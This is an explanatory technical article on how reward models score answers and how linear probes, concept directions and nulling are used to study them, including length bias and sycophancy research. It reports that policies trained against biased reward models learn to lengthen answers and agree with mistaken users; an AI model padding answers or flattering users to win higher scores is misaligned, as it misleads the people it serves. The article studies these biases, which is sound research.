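# Linear probes and concept directions in reward models

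## How a reward model scores an answer, and what a direction in it is

A reward model is a language model trained to score an answer to a prompt with a single number, higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers mainly use the scores to train another language model, the policy, or to select from the policy's answers without changing it. Training the policy to produce high-scoring answers is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can also use the scores to choose which answers go into a training set. With either training or selection, a feature that raises the score without improving the answer tends to appear in the finished assistant's answers.

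Research on concept directions looks for such features inside the network. As a reward model processes text, it computes long vectors of numbers called activations. A concept direction is a vector in the same space that is meant to represent one concept, such as quality, length, hedging or flattery. With a good direction for length, a researcher could check whether the score depends on length, and perhaps remove the dependence without retraining. Most of this work dates from 2024 to 2026, and it uses fairly little linear algebra.

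### Training on preference pairs

People find it hard to say that an answer deserves 6.3 points and much easier to say which of two answers is better. The training data are therefore preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one of them marked as preferred. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a strength pᵢ > 0 and supposes that a judge picks i over j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e to the power of a score r turns this into

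P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training loss from this by maximum likelihood. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it is

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

If the two answers score the same, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives 1 − σ(Δ) as the factor that scales each pair's effect on the weights, where Δ is the preferred answer's lead. The factor is 0.12 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points, 0.5 for a tie and 0.88 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this procedure amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

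This loss doesn't depend on the absolute level of the scores. A score of 7 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, such as a 5. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives the shifted score as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt alone. Comparisons within a prompt and best-of-N choices are the same under r′ as under r.

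So the training guarantees only the score differences between answers to the same prompt, but the offsets between prompts can still carry information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took answers to many prompts, kept the top-scoring 30 percent of the whole pool, and then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. The subtraction should have helped if the offsets were arbitrary, but for three open reward models trained on preference pairs it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Presumably a network that scores every prompt with the same weights learns something about how answers to different prompts compare, even though the training doesn't require it.

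It is better to find directions by comparing answers to the same prompt. A direction built by contrasting answers to different prompts may capture the offset c(x), which doesn't affect which answer is preferred.

### Two early findings

Much of the interest in looking inside reward models comes from two biases. Researchers first documented both by giving the models answers and recording only the scores. The figures that follow are dated, since they describe models from 2023.

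A reward model has length bias if its score depends on an answer's length even when quality is held fixed. For *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets, generated eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score within each set of eight. The correlation averaged 0.72 for WebGPT (long-form question answering), 0.55 for technical questions from Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. The training labels favored longer answers much less strongly. In WebGPT, the longer answer was preferred only 55.7 percent of the time, the smallest imbalance of the three, yet its reward model had the strongest correlation. When the team trained a policy against that model, average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2 percent of the gain in score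 remained in comparisons between answers of similar length.

Sycophancy in a reward model means favouring answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. The user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The agreeing answer usually lost to a correction that also explained the mistake, though it still won 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

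Both comparisons set a truthful answer against an agreeing one, and they differed only in how helpful the truthful answer was. Much of the 95 percent therefore probably reflects a preference for detail and polish. The team had also used another reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates, so that it would be as convincing as possible.

Later work complicates both accounts. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer reward models penalise long answers, apparently because their developers overcorrected, and that reward models still favour agreement with mistaken users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares checkpoints from successive stages of training and traces most of the sycophancy in finished assistants to pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, with preference training in a secondary role. *From Preference Data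 to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three preference datasets and reports that preferred answers are only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate. A reward model may therefore have learned something closer to "agree when the user is right" than to flattery, which would make a clean sycophancy direction harder to find.

### From text to a score

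These models are transformers, which split the prompt and answer into tokens and keep one activation for each token, updating it layer by layer. In a left-to-right model, each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation draws on the complete answer.

To make a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and attach a linear layer with a single output, the reward head. The score is

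r = w·h + b.

Here h is the final layer's activation at the last non-padding token, w is a vector of weights with as many entries as h, and b is a constant. The constant cancels when two scores are compared, so the model's preferences depend only on the dot product of w and h. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that many of these experiments use, has 32 layers, and its h has 4,096 entries.

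Training usually changes the layers below the head as well as the head itself, so a reward model's h differs from the activation the original language model would produce for the same text. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) therefore calls h a "preference representation".

The vector h is a sum built up across the model's layers. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which transforms the information at each token. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, takes the dot product of w with each term of that sum. This splits the score exactly into one contribution from each sublayer, one from the input embedding, and the constant b. The split can mislead about causes, because later sublayers take the output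 of earlier ones as input, so deleting one sublayer also changes the contributions of those after it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The 4,096 entries of h are unlabelled, and individual entries may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The reason to look at directions is the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The weak form of the hypothesis covers some of the features a network uses, and the strong form covers all of them.

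The strong form is false as a universal claim. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples: language models place the days of the week on a circle and some numbers on a spiral, and a small recurrent network stored token positions in concentric layers. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because it claims only that some features are linear, and finding a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict that.

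Lee and colleagues propose testing a narrower claim about one feature in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. Results from a network trained on records of Othello games show why these details matter. Linear probes trained to identify the stone on each square as black or white were right 62 to 75 percent of the time. Probes trained to identify it as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99 percent. The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stone was on each square, while the researchers had first probed for color.

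Most studies of language models find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, while a reward model's head takes its input from the last layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can change from layer to layer and are rarely exactly orthogonal, so moving an activation along one usually shifts it slightly along others. In a reward model with a linear head, the score is a linear function of h by construction, but whether length or sycophancy has a direction in h has to be tested for each model.

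### Two ways of finding a direction

Both standard methods start from activations with labels, y = 1 where the concept is present and y = 0 where it is absent. The first trains a linear probe by logistic regression. It models the probability that the concept is present as σ(θ·h + c) and chooses θ and c to minimise

−Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(θ·hᵢ + c) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(θ·hᵢ + c)) ].

The vector θ is the concept direction. For a quantity such as word count, ordinary linear regression does the same job. The other method needs no fitting. It averages the activations of each group and subtracts:

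v = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the mean activation with the concept and μ₋ the mean without it. Researchers usually rescale v to length 1.

The difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions even on clean data, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. Suppose a concept t, equal to +1 or −1, moves the activation along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature s, which varies widely, moves it along (1, 1). The activation is then (t + s, s). If s has the same average in the t = +1 and t = −1 groups, it cancels out of the difference of means, which is (2, 0), the concept's own direction. Logistic regression gives the direction that best separates the groups, which is near (1, −1), because the dot product of that vector with the activation is exactly t.

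The direction (1, −1) is better than (1, 0) for detecting the concept but worse for changing it. Adding (1, −1) to an activation is the same as adding 2 × (1, 0) and subtracting (1, 1), so it raises t by 2 but also lowers s by 1. This fits what Marks and Tegmark observed in language models reading true and false statements, where difference-of-means directions classified about as well as the alternatives and had more causal influence on the output. For detection on data like the training data, they multiply v by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which restores the tilt. Fein and colleagues use the difference of means for their reward model experiments. The method depends on s averaging out. If long answers in the sample also tend to be better, v will mix length with quality.

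The reward head is closely related to these probes. With the activations held fixed, Bradley–Terry training fits w by logistic regression on the differences h⁺ − h⁻ between the activations for preferred and rejected answers, so w is in effect a direction for which answer the annotator chose.

### Encoded, aligned, used

Given a direction v for length, a researcher can test three separate claims. Length is *encoded* if a probe can recover it from the activations of answers the probe has not seen. The direction is *aligned* with the reward head if w·v differs from zero; papers commonly report the cosine, w·v / (‖w‖‖v‖). Length is *used* if changing its representation changes the score. Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it, and they stress that even an accurate probe is evidence only about whether the representation has formed.

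A toy reward model with three-dimensional activations makes the distinction concrete. Let w = (3, 1, 0) and b = 0, and take two answers to one prompt:

- A has activation (1, 2, 5) and scores 3×1 + 1×2 + 0×5 = 5.
- B has activation (2, 1, 1) and scores 3×2 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 7.

The model scores B 2 points higher than A, which corresponds to a probability of σ(2), or 88 percent, that B is preferred. Suppose the third coordinate is exactly the answer's length in hundreds of words, so that A has 500 words and B has 100. A probe along (0, 0, 1) would recover length without error. But w is zero in that coordinate, so the score doesn't use the length encoded there, and extending A to 5,000 words would not change its score through that coordinate.

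This model's scores could still correlate with length across many answers if longer answers tended to have a larger first coordinate. A correlation like the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured could therefore occur even if the head gives the length direction no weight.

In the final activation, alignment and use are equivalent. Adding αv to h changes the score by exactly α(w·v), so doing this in an experiment can only confirm the dot product. How much a direction matters for a particular pair also depends on how far apart the two answers lie along it. For a direction v of length 1, its contribution to B's lead is (w·v) × (v·h_B − v·h_A). In the toy model, the first coordinate contributes +3, the second −1 and the third 0, for a total lead of 2. A direction with a small cosine can therefore outweigh one with a large cosine if answers vary enough along it.

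### Nulling a direction, and editing the head instead

Nulling removes from an activation its component along a direction. For a direction p of length 1, Fein and colleagues write it as

h_null = h − α(p·h)p,

with a strength α that they set to 1 in nearly all their experiments, for complete removal. In the toy model, nulling the second coordinate turns A into (1, 0, 5) and B into (2, 0, 1). The scores become 3 and 6, and B's lead grows from 2 points to 3, because the second coordinate had been working in A's favour.

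To null several directions at once, one first makes them orthogonal to each other and of length 1, and then collects them in the matrix P = Σₖ pₖpₖᵀ. The nulled activation is (I − αP)h, where I is the identity matrix. P is symmetric, so it can move from one side of the dot product to the other:

w·(I − αP)h = ((I − αP)w)·h.

The left side applies the original head to a nulled activation, and the right side applies an edited head, w − αPw, to the original activation. The two sides give identical scores for every possible answer. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) subtract αPw from the head directly, while Fein and colleagues null the activation. The two methods are equivalent when they use the same directions and the same α. In the toy example, the edited head is (3, 0, 0), which again gives the answers scores of 3 and 6.

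Because of this equivalence, nulling p doesn't change the score if w·p is zero, no matter how well p detects its concept. An α of 1 removes the direction's effect on the score, and a larger α reverses the sign of that effect. Nulling p in the final activation leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the concept stays encoded in every layer and only its influence on the score changes.

Removing a direction that is slightly off can introduce a new influence on the score. For example, p = (0, 0.6, 0.8) mixes the second coordinate with length. Since w·p = 0.6, the edited head is w − 0.6p = (3, 0.64, −0.48), and the scores become 1.88 and 6.16. Because p includes length, the edited head deducts 0.48 points for every hundred words, although the original head gave length no weight.

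This all assumes that a single fixed vector w is applied directly to the activation being edited, which is not true of several designs. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) has a small network as its head, made up of a linear layer from 2,048 inputs to 512 units, a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) and a second linear layer that outputs one number. Nulling an activation is still equivalent to editing the first linear layer, but there is no single w to compare a direction with, and the effect on the score varies between answers depending on which of the 512 units are above zero. ArmoRM, another widely used reward model, scores 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so its effective w also changes with the prompt. Nadaf's library uses the average of the 19 vectors instead.

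Normalisation causes a subtler problem. Just before the head, the model rescales the activation to a standard size, so nulling a direction before this step also changes the rest of the activation. For example, removing the second coordinate from A shrinks its length from √30 to √26, so after rescaling the remaining coordinates come out about 7 percent larger than they otherwise would.

The equivalence fails most at earlier layers. Many nonlinear attention and feed-forward computations separate a middle layer from the head. Later layers may rebuild the missing component from other tokens or from correlated features, or its removal may change their outputs in ways that a dot product with w can't predict. The effect of nulling at such a layer can only be found by running the rest of the network and comparing the scores.

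## Probing reward models for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities

The labels used to train a reward model record which answer was preferred, but not why. A network trained on them might still represent helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness as separate qualities. If it does, a linear probe should be able to recover each of them from h, the final activation that the reward head turns into a score. *Probing Preference Representations* (AAAI 2026) tests this with a benchmark called MRMBench on 35 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, most of them reward models.

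### Six probing tasks

In each MRMBench task, a classifier predicts how a single answer was rated. The harmlessness ratings come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with harm grades from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The ratings for the other five tasks (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) come from HelpSteer, in which human annotators graded each answer from 0 to 4 on every attribute. The researchers merged these grades into two classes for an Easy version and three for a Hard one. In the Easy helpfulness task, grades 0 to 2 count as unhelpful and grades 3 and 4 as helpful. In the Hard task, grade 2 is a separate class, "partially helpful".

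The researchers freeze the reward model and train only a new linear layer, which takes h as input and has one column of weights per class. With two classes, this is the logistic regression probe described earlier. They train the layer in one pass through roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers and test it on about 1,000 others.

The table gives Easy accuracies, in percent, for two of the stronger reward models and for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model GPM was trained from. The first column of figures is an inferred baseline, the accuracy of a probe that always gives the same answer.

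| Task | Same answer every time | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 87.5 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 69.4 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Coherence | 72.5 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 72.6 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Average | 74.4 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 80.6 |

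The baseline figures are the results of a small reward model, RM-Gemma-2B. An unrelated model built on OpenLLaMA 3B matches it to within 0.2 points on all six tasks, which would be unlikely if both probes were really classifying. The harmlessness results also suggest that RM-Gemma-2B's probe isn't classifying. It scores 54.5 percent on the Easy version and 45.5 percent on the Hard one. These add up to exactly 100, as they would if the probe always predicted "harmful" on Easy and "harmless" on Hard.

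Only the harmlessness results clearly beat this baseline. An accuracy of 91 percent on complexity roughly matches it, because about 91 percent of the test answers belong to one class. URM has the highest average in the benchmark, yet it beats the baseline by only 3 points on helpfulness and 1 on correctness.

The other qualities may still be encoded in h. Helpful answers make up 58 percent of the training set but apparently 72 percent of the test set, so the probe learns its threshold on a different mix. A probe that classified 70 percent of each class correctly would score below the 72 percent baseline, even though it was picking up information about helpfulness. Averaging the accuracy over the classes would have distinguished such a probe from one that picked up nothing.

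The Hard version gives somewhat better evidence. There URM reaches 75.0 percent on helpfulness, 52.1 on correctness, 60.5 on complexity and 70.1 on verbosity, where the most common class would give about 72, 47, 53 and 62. Coherence remains doubtful, since no model clearly beats the baseline on either version. (The table lists 90.9 percent for one model, UltraRM-13B, but its Easy results seem to have slipped by a column.)

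The researchers also probed four layers in each of two reward models, and the last layer gave the best accuracy. In ordinary language models the middle layers usually give the best accuracy, so preference training may bring this information to the last layer, where the reward head can use it.

### Probe accuracy and the policies trained afterwards

To test whether probe accuracy matters in practice, the researchers trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. They then trained the same starting policy against each reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used GPT-4 to compare each trained policy's answers with the starting policy's.

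The correlation between the reward model's Hard accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8 for every dimension, and 0.89 for overall quality. Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, had a correlation of only 0.34 with the same win rates. These figures are rough because they come from ten reward models. The 95 percent interval is about 0.6 to 0.97 for the 0.89 correlation and about −0.4 to 0.8 for the 0.34 correlation.

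The cause of the correlation is also unclear. The experiment deliberately varied the amount of preference data, and more data probably improves both the probe and the policy. The verbosity result makes this explanation more likely. GPT-4 had to pick the more *concise* answer, so reward models that encoded verbosity better produced policies that wrote more concisely. Better encoding alone gives no reason to expect shorter answers, because a probe reads verbosity equally well whether the head rewards or penalises it.

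### Measuring distance to a centroid

The same paper proposes a second method, inference-time probing, to find out which qualities a particular score relies on. For each quality, the researchers group about 1,000 labelled answers by class and average the activations in each group to get a centroid c. They then compute the distance ‖h − c‖ from a new answer's activation h to each centroid, and interpret a small distance as a sign that the score relies on that quality.

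One of their examples is a refusal to answer the prompt "How to make a pipe bomb?" Its activation lies close to the harmlessness centroids, which seems reasonable. The activations of other answers lie far from every centroid, and the researchers concede that "the underlying mechanism remains uncertain" for these.

A more basic problem with the method is that distance doesn't depend on the reward head. In the toy model from the previous section, the head gave the third coordinate no weight, yet a large difference in that coordinate would put an answer far from a centroid. The pipe bomb result may also mostly reflect the topic of the request, because the harmlessness centroids come from a dataset full of dangerous requests and the other centroids come from HelpSteer.

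Distance from the centroids seems useful as a filter. During PPO training, the researchers discarded answers that lay more than 140 units from every centroid. The resulting policy won 62.5 percent of its comparisons, against 57.3 percent for ordinary PPO and 54.3 percent when they discarded the same number of answers at random. In a follow-up, the win rate was 63.5 percent with two centroids per dimension and 63.0 percent with one. A single centroid is the average of all the labelled answers, so it can't distinguish helpful answers from unhelpful ones. The filter therefore probably works by detecting answers unlike the labelled data, on which the reward model is less reliable.

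### ArmoRM and its 19 named scores

MRMBench adds probes to a finished reward model to study it. An earlier design, ArmoRM, uses such probes to produce the score itself. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* because they wanted a score that people could break down into named parts.

"Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts" takes an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference pairs, freezes everything below the head, and replaces the head with a linear layer. The layer has 19 outputs, each fitted by regression to one set of ratings. These include helpfulness, correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer, truthfulness and honesty from UltraFeedback, a safety label and several measures of code quality. Because the layers below the head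 didn't change, their activations could be saved once and the linear layer fitted on a CPU. The HelpSteer ratings came from people and the UltraFeedback ratings from GPT-4.

A small gating network reads the activation at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the 19 scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.3 and 0.95. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, which might suit a maths question, the detailed answer gets 0.85 and the refusal 0.365. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, for a dangerous request, the refusal scores higher, at 0.82 to the detailed answer's 0.50. The researchers trained the gating network on preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, keeping the backbone and the 19 outputs fixed.

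Most of the scores turned out to be strongly correlated with the verbosity score, and non-negative weights can't cancel a bias that all the parts share. The researchers therefore adjusted each score rᵢ:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity.

They chose each λᵢ so that the rank correlation between rᵢ′ and the verbosity score was zero on UltraFeedback. Since every score is linear in h, this is equivalent to replacing the weight vector wᵢ with wᵢ − λᵢw_verbosity. Like nulling, this edits the head, but they set the size of the edit using a correlation in a dataset.

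This guarantee holds only on average over UltraFeedback, for each score separately, and for *predicted* verbosity rather than word count. On other prompts, the adjusted scores may still rise or fall with length, and so may their weighted sum, because the weights change with the prompt. If longer answers in UltraFeedback really were better, the adjustment also removed some credit they deserved.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) still uses the basic design. It first trains a reward model on 95,017 preference pairs, then freezes it and fits five linear probes, one for each dimension of a rubric. The probes use activations pooled from several layers instead of only the last one.

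### What a name guarantees

A "correctness" score comes from a regression on annotators' ratings of correctness. How well it separates correctness from helpfulness depends on how much the two sets of ratings differ, and in the HelpSteer datasets they differ little. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that helpfulness has a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, and about 0.25 with both complexity and verbosity. For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness.

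Linear regression makes the consequence exact. Put both ratings on a standard scale and split correctness into 0.85 times helpfulness plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with helpfulness. Least-squares weights depend linearly on the ratings, so if both fits use the same answers,

w_correctness = 0.85 w_helpfulness + w_remainder.

When helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.85, helpfulness leaves about 27 percent of the variance in correctness unexplained. At a correlation of 0.94, it leaves about 11 percent. Some of this remainder comes from disagreement or carelessness among annotators. If h contains nothing that predicts the remainder, the directions for helpfulness and correctness are parallel, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two qualities.

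The same concern applies to MRMBench, where a correctness probe could do fairly well by detecting general helpfulness. A more demanding test would use answers whose helpfulness and correctness ratings differ, such as an accurate reply to the wrong question. This is less of a concern for verbosity and complexity, whose ratings are much less correlated with helpfulness. However, HelpSteer2 annotators agreed less about complexity and coherence, even after quality control. Their agreement was only about 0.43 for these two attributes, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness.

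### Inherited or learned

The language model underlying a reward model has already been trained on many good and bad answers, so it may contain these features before preference training. Running the same probe before and after preference training would test this, and the MRMBench table allows a rough version of that comparison. GPM scores 10.5 points higher on harmlessness than the chat model it was trained from, and between 2 and 5 points higher on each of the other dimensions. But the chat model already scores 26 points above the baseline on harmlessness, so GPM appears to have inherited most of that ability.

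LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct isn't a clean starting point, though, because Meta had already trained its Llama 3 chat models on preference data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) makes a better comparison, between pretrained models and versions of them after preference training. Its probes predict which answer in a preference pair is labeled "preferred". Across three model families and three datasets, accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points. With Llama 3.2 3B, for example, it went from 61.5 to 61.0 percent on one dataset and from 79.0 to 80.4 on another. These are chat models without a reward head, and the probes detect overall preference, not a named quality such as helpfulness. Still, the result suggests that most of what a linear probe can find is there before preference training.

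*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a similarly small change in a different architecture that runs the same layers several times. A probe was right 55.5 percent of the time on the base model and 56.5 and 57.0 percent on two tuned versions. Only the larger gain was statistically significant.

Preference training can also weaken distinctions a model learned in pretraining. Galatolo and Beloucif found that for PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, preferred and rejected answers were clearly separated in a pretrained model but much less so after standard alignment. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models trained on labels from a weaker model. Compared with plain training, a method designed to preserve the original representations raised probe accuracy by 4 to 5 points on two datasets and by about 1 point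 on a third.

Reward models also inherit biases in their scores from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words. When the researchers trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on identical data, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. Training on around 100,000 pairs or more reduced it further.

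### Encoded, and possibly unused

Two models in MRMBench show that a probe can reveal little about a reward model's score. ArmoRM took its frozen backbone from FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1, an ordinary reward model. The two compute the same h for the same text, and their probe accuracies on the six Hard tasks are identical. But they rank answers differently, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues report RewardBench scores of 89.0 for ArmoRM and 83.6 for FsfairX.

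The difference arises entirely after the point where the probe reads h. Probing therefore gives firm evidence that reward models encode harmlessness and more tentative evidence that they encode helpfulness and correctness, but it does not show whether a model uses these qualities to compute a given score.

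## What a successful probe does and does not prove

A probe that predicts length or flattery from a reward model's activations may be detecting a concept that doesn't affect the score. It may instead be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept, or it may have memorised its labels. Researchers identified most of these problems between 2019 and 2022, using networks that predict words or compare sentences. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find the same problems in much larger models, and they can affect reward models too.

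### Probes that memorise their labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. They first trained probes on part-of-speech tagging, where a probe takes the activation for a word in ELMo, an early language model, and predicts one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "cat" was assigned the adverb tag, every "cat" in the data counted as an adverb. A probe can predict these random tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

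They call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe can memorise random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

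Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because the first layer makes words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same control tag, so the best probe for the control task is one that only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. More bits are needed when the probe requires many examples or a complicated rule, so this measure penalises memorising without a separate control task.

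Researchers who study reward models can't copy Hewitt and Liang's control directly, because it relies on the same words appearing in the training and test data. In a reward model, h represents a whole answer, which normally appears only once. A probe trained on a random label for each answer would therefore be right about half the time on new answers, however much it had memorised. Its accuracy on the training answers wouldn't help either, because when h has 4,096 entries, a linear probe can normally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 answers.

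Answers can also share a prompt, a source dataset or the model that wrote them, and a probe can memorise those features. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar shared feature, position in the text. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model to answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

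For a reward model, the equivalent control would give all answers to a prompt the same random label. Putting all of a prompt's answers in the same set, either training or test, avoids this problem.

An accuracy far below chance can also be a sign of a flawed experiment. The first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* reported that a probe reading one reply at a time predicted whether people had preferred that reply with only 21.75 percent accuracy, and concluded that preference was mainly a relation between two replies. A later version identifies that figure as an artifact, reports 54.9 percent instead and withdraws the conclusion.

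### Encoded without being needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks keep information that their task gives them no reason to keep. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one experiment, they trained networks only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so that tense couldn't help with the decision. They then probed for tense using sentences in both the past and the present. For one network, the probe was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent when the network was trained on the usual mix of tenses and 50 percent for guessing.

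Most of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 percent, again with or without variation in tense. That is still above chance, but the researchers sorted the sentences by tense automatically and probably let some present-tense ones through.

In one artificial task, networks had to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, even though it had nothing to do with the task. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

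A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, and h has thousands of entries. A probe for length or hedging would therefore probably be accurate even if preference training had made no use of either.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a linear probe for truth the chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct uses. They split the probe into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

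Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer changed 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The first result is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen those features partly for that influence. The 6 percent is more informative, because removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did. In a repeat with five random seeds, the gap was smaller, at 10.5 percent for the shared features and 5.9 percent for the probe-only ones.

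### Removing a concept completely

We can test directly whether a network uses a concept by removing the concept and seeing what changes. Removing a single direction may not be enough, because a network can hold the same information in several places. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a label y is stored twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without error. If the reward head were w = (0, 1), this removal would not change the score.

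*Iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP, deals with this by repeating the removal. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the method, which works as follows for a concept with two values:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept and rescale its weights to a vector p₁ of length 1.
2. Null that direction in every activation: h₁ = h − (p₁·h)p₁.
3. Train a new probe on h₁, which gives p₂, and null that direction too.
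4. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so removing them one at a time gives the same result as nulling them all at once with α = 1. In Jiang's example, the second round removes the second coordinate and, with it, the remaining information about the label.

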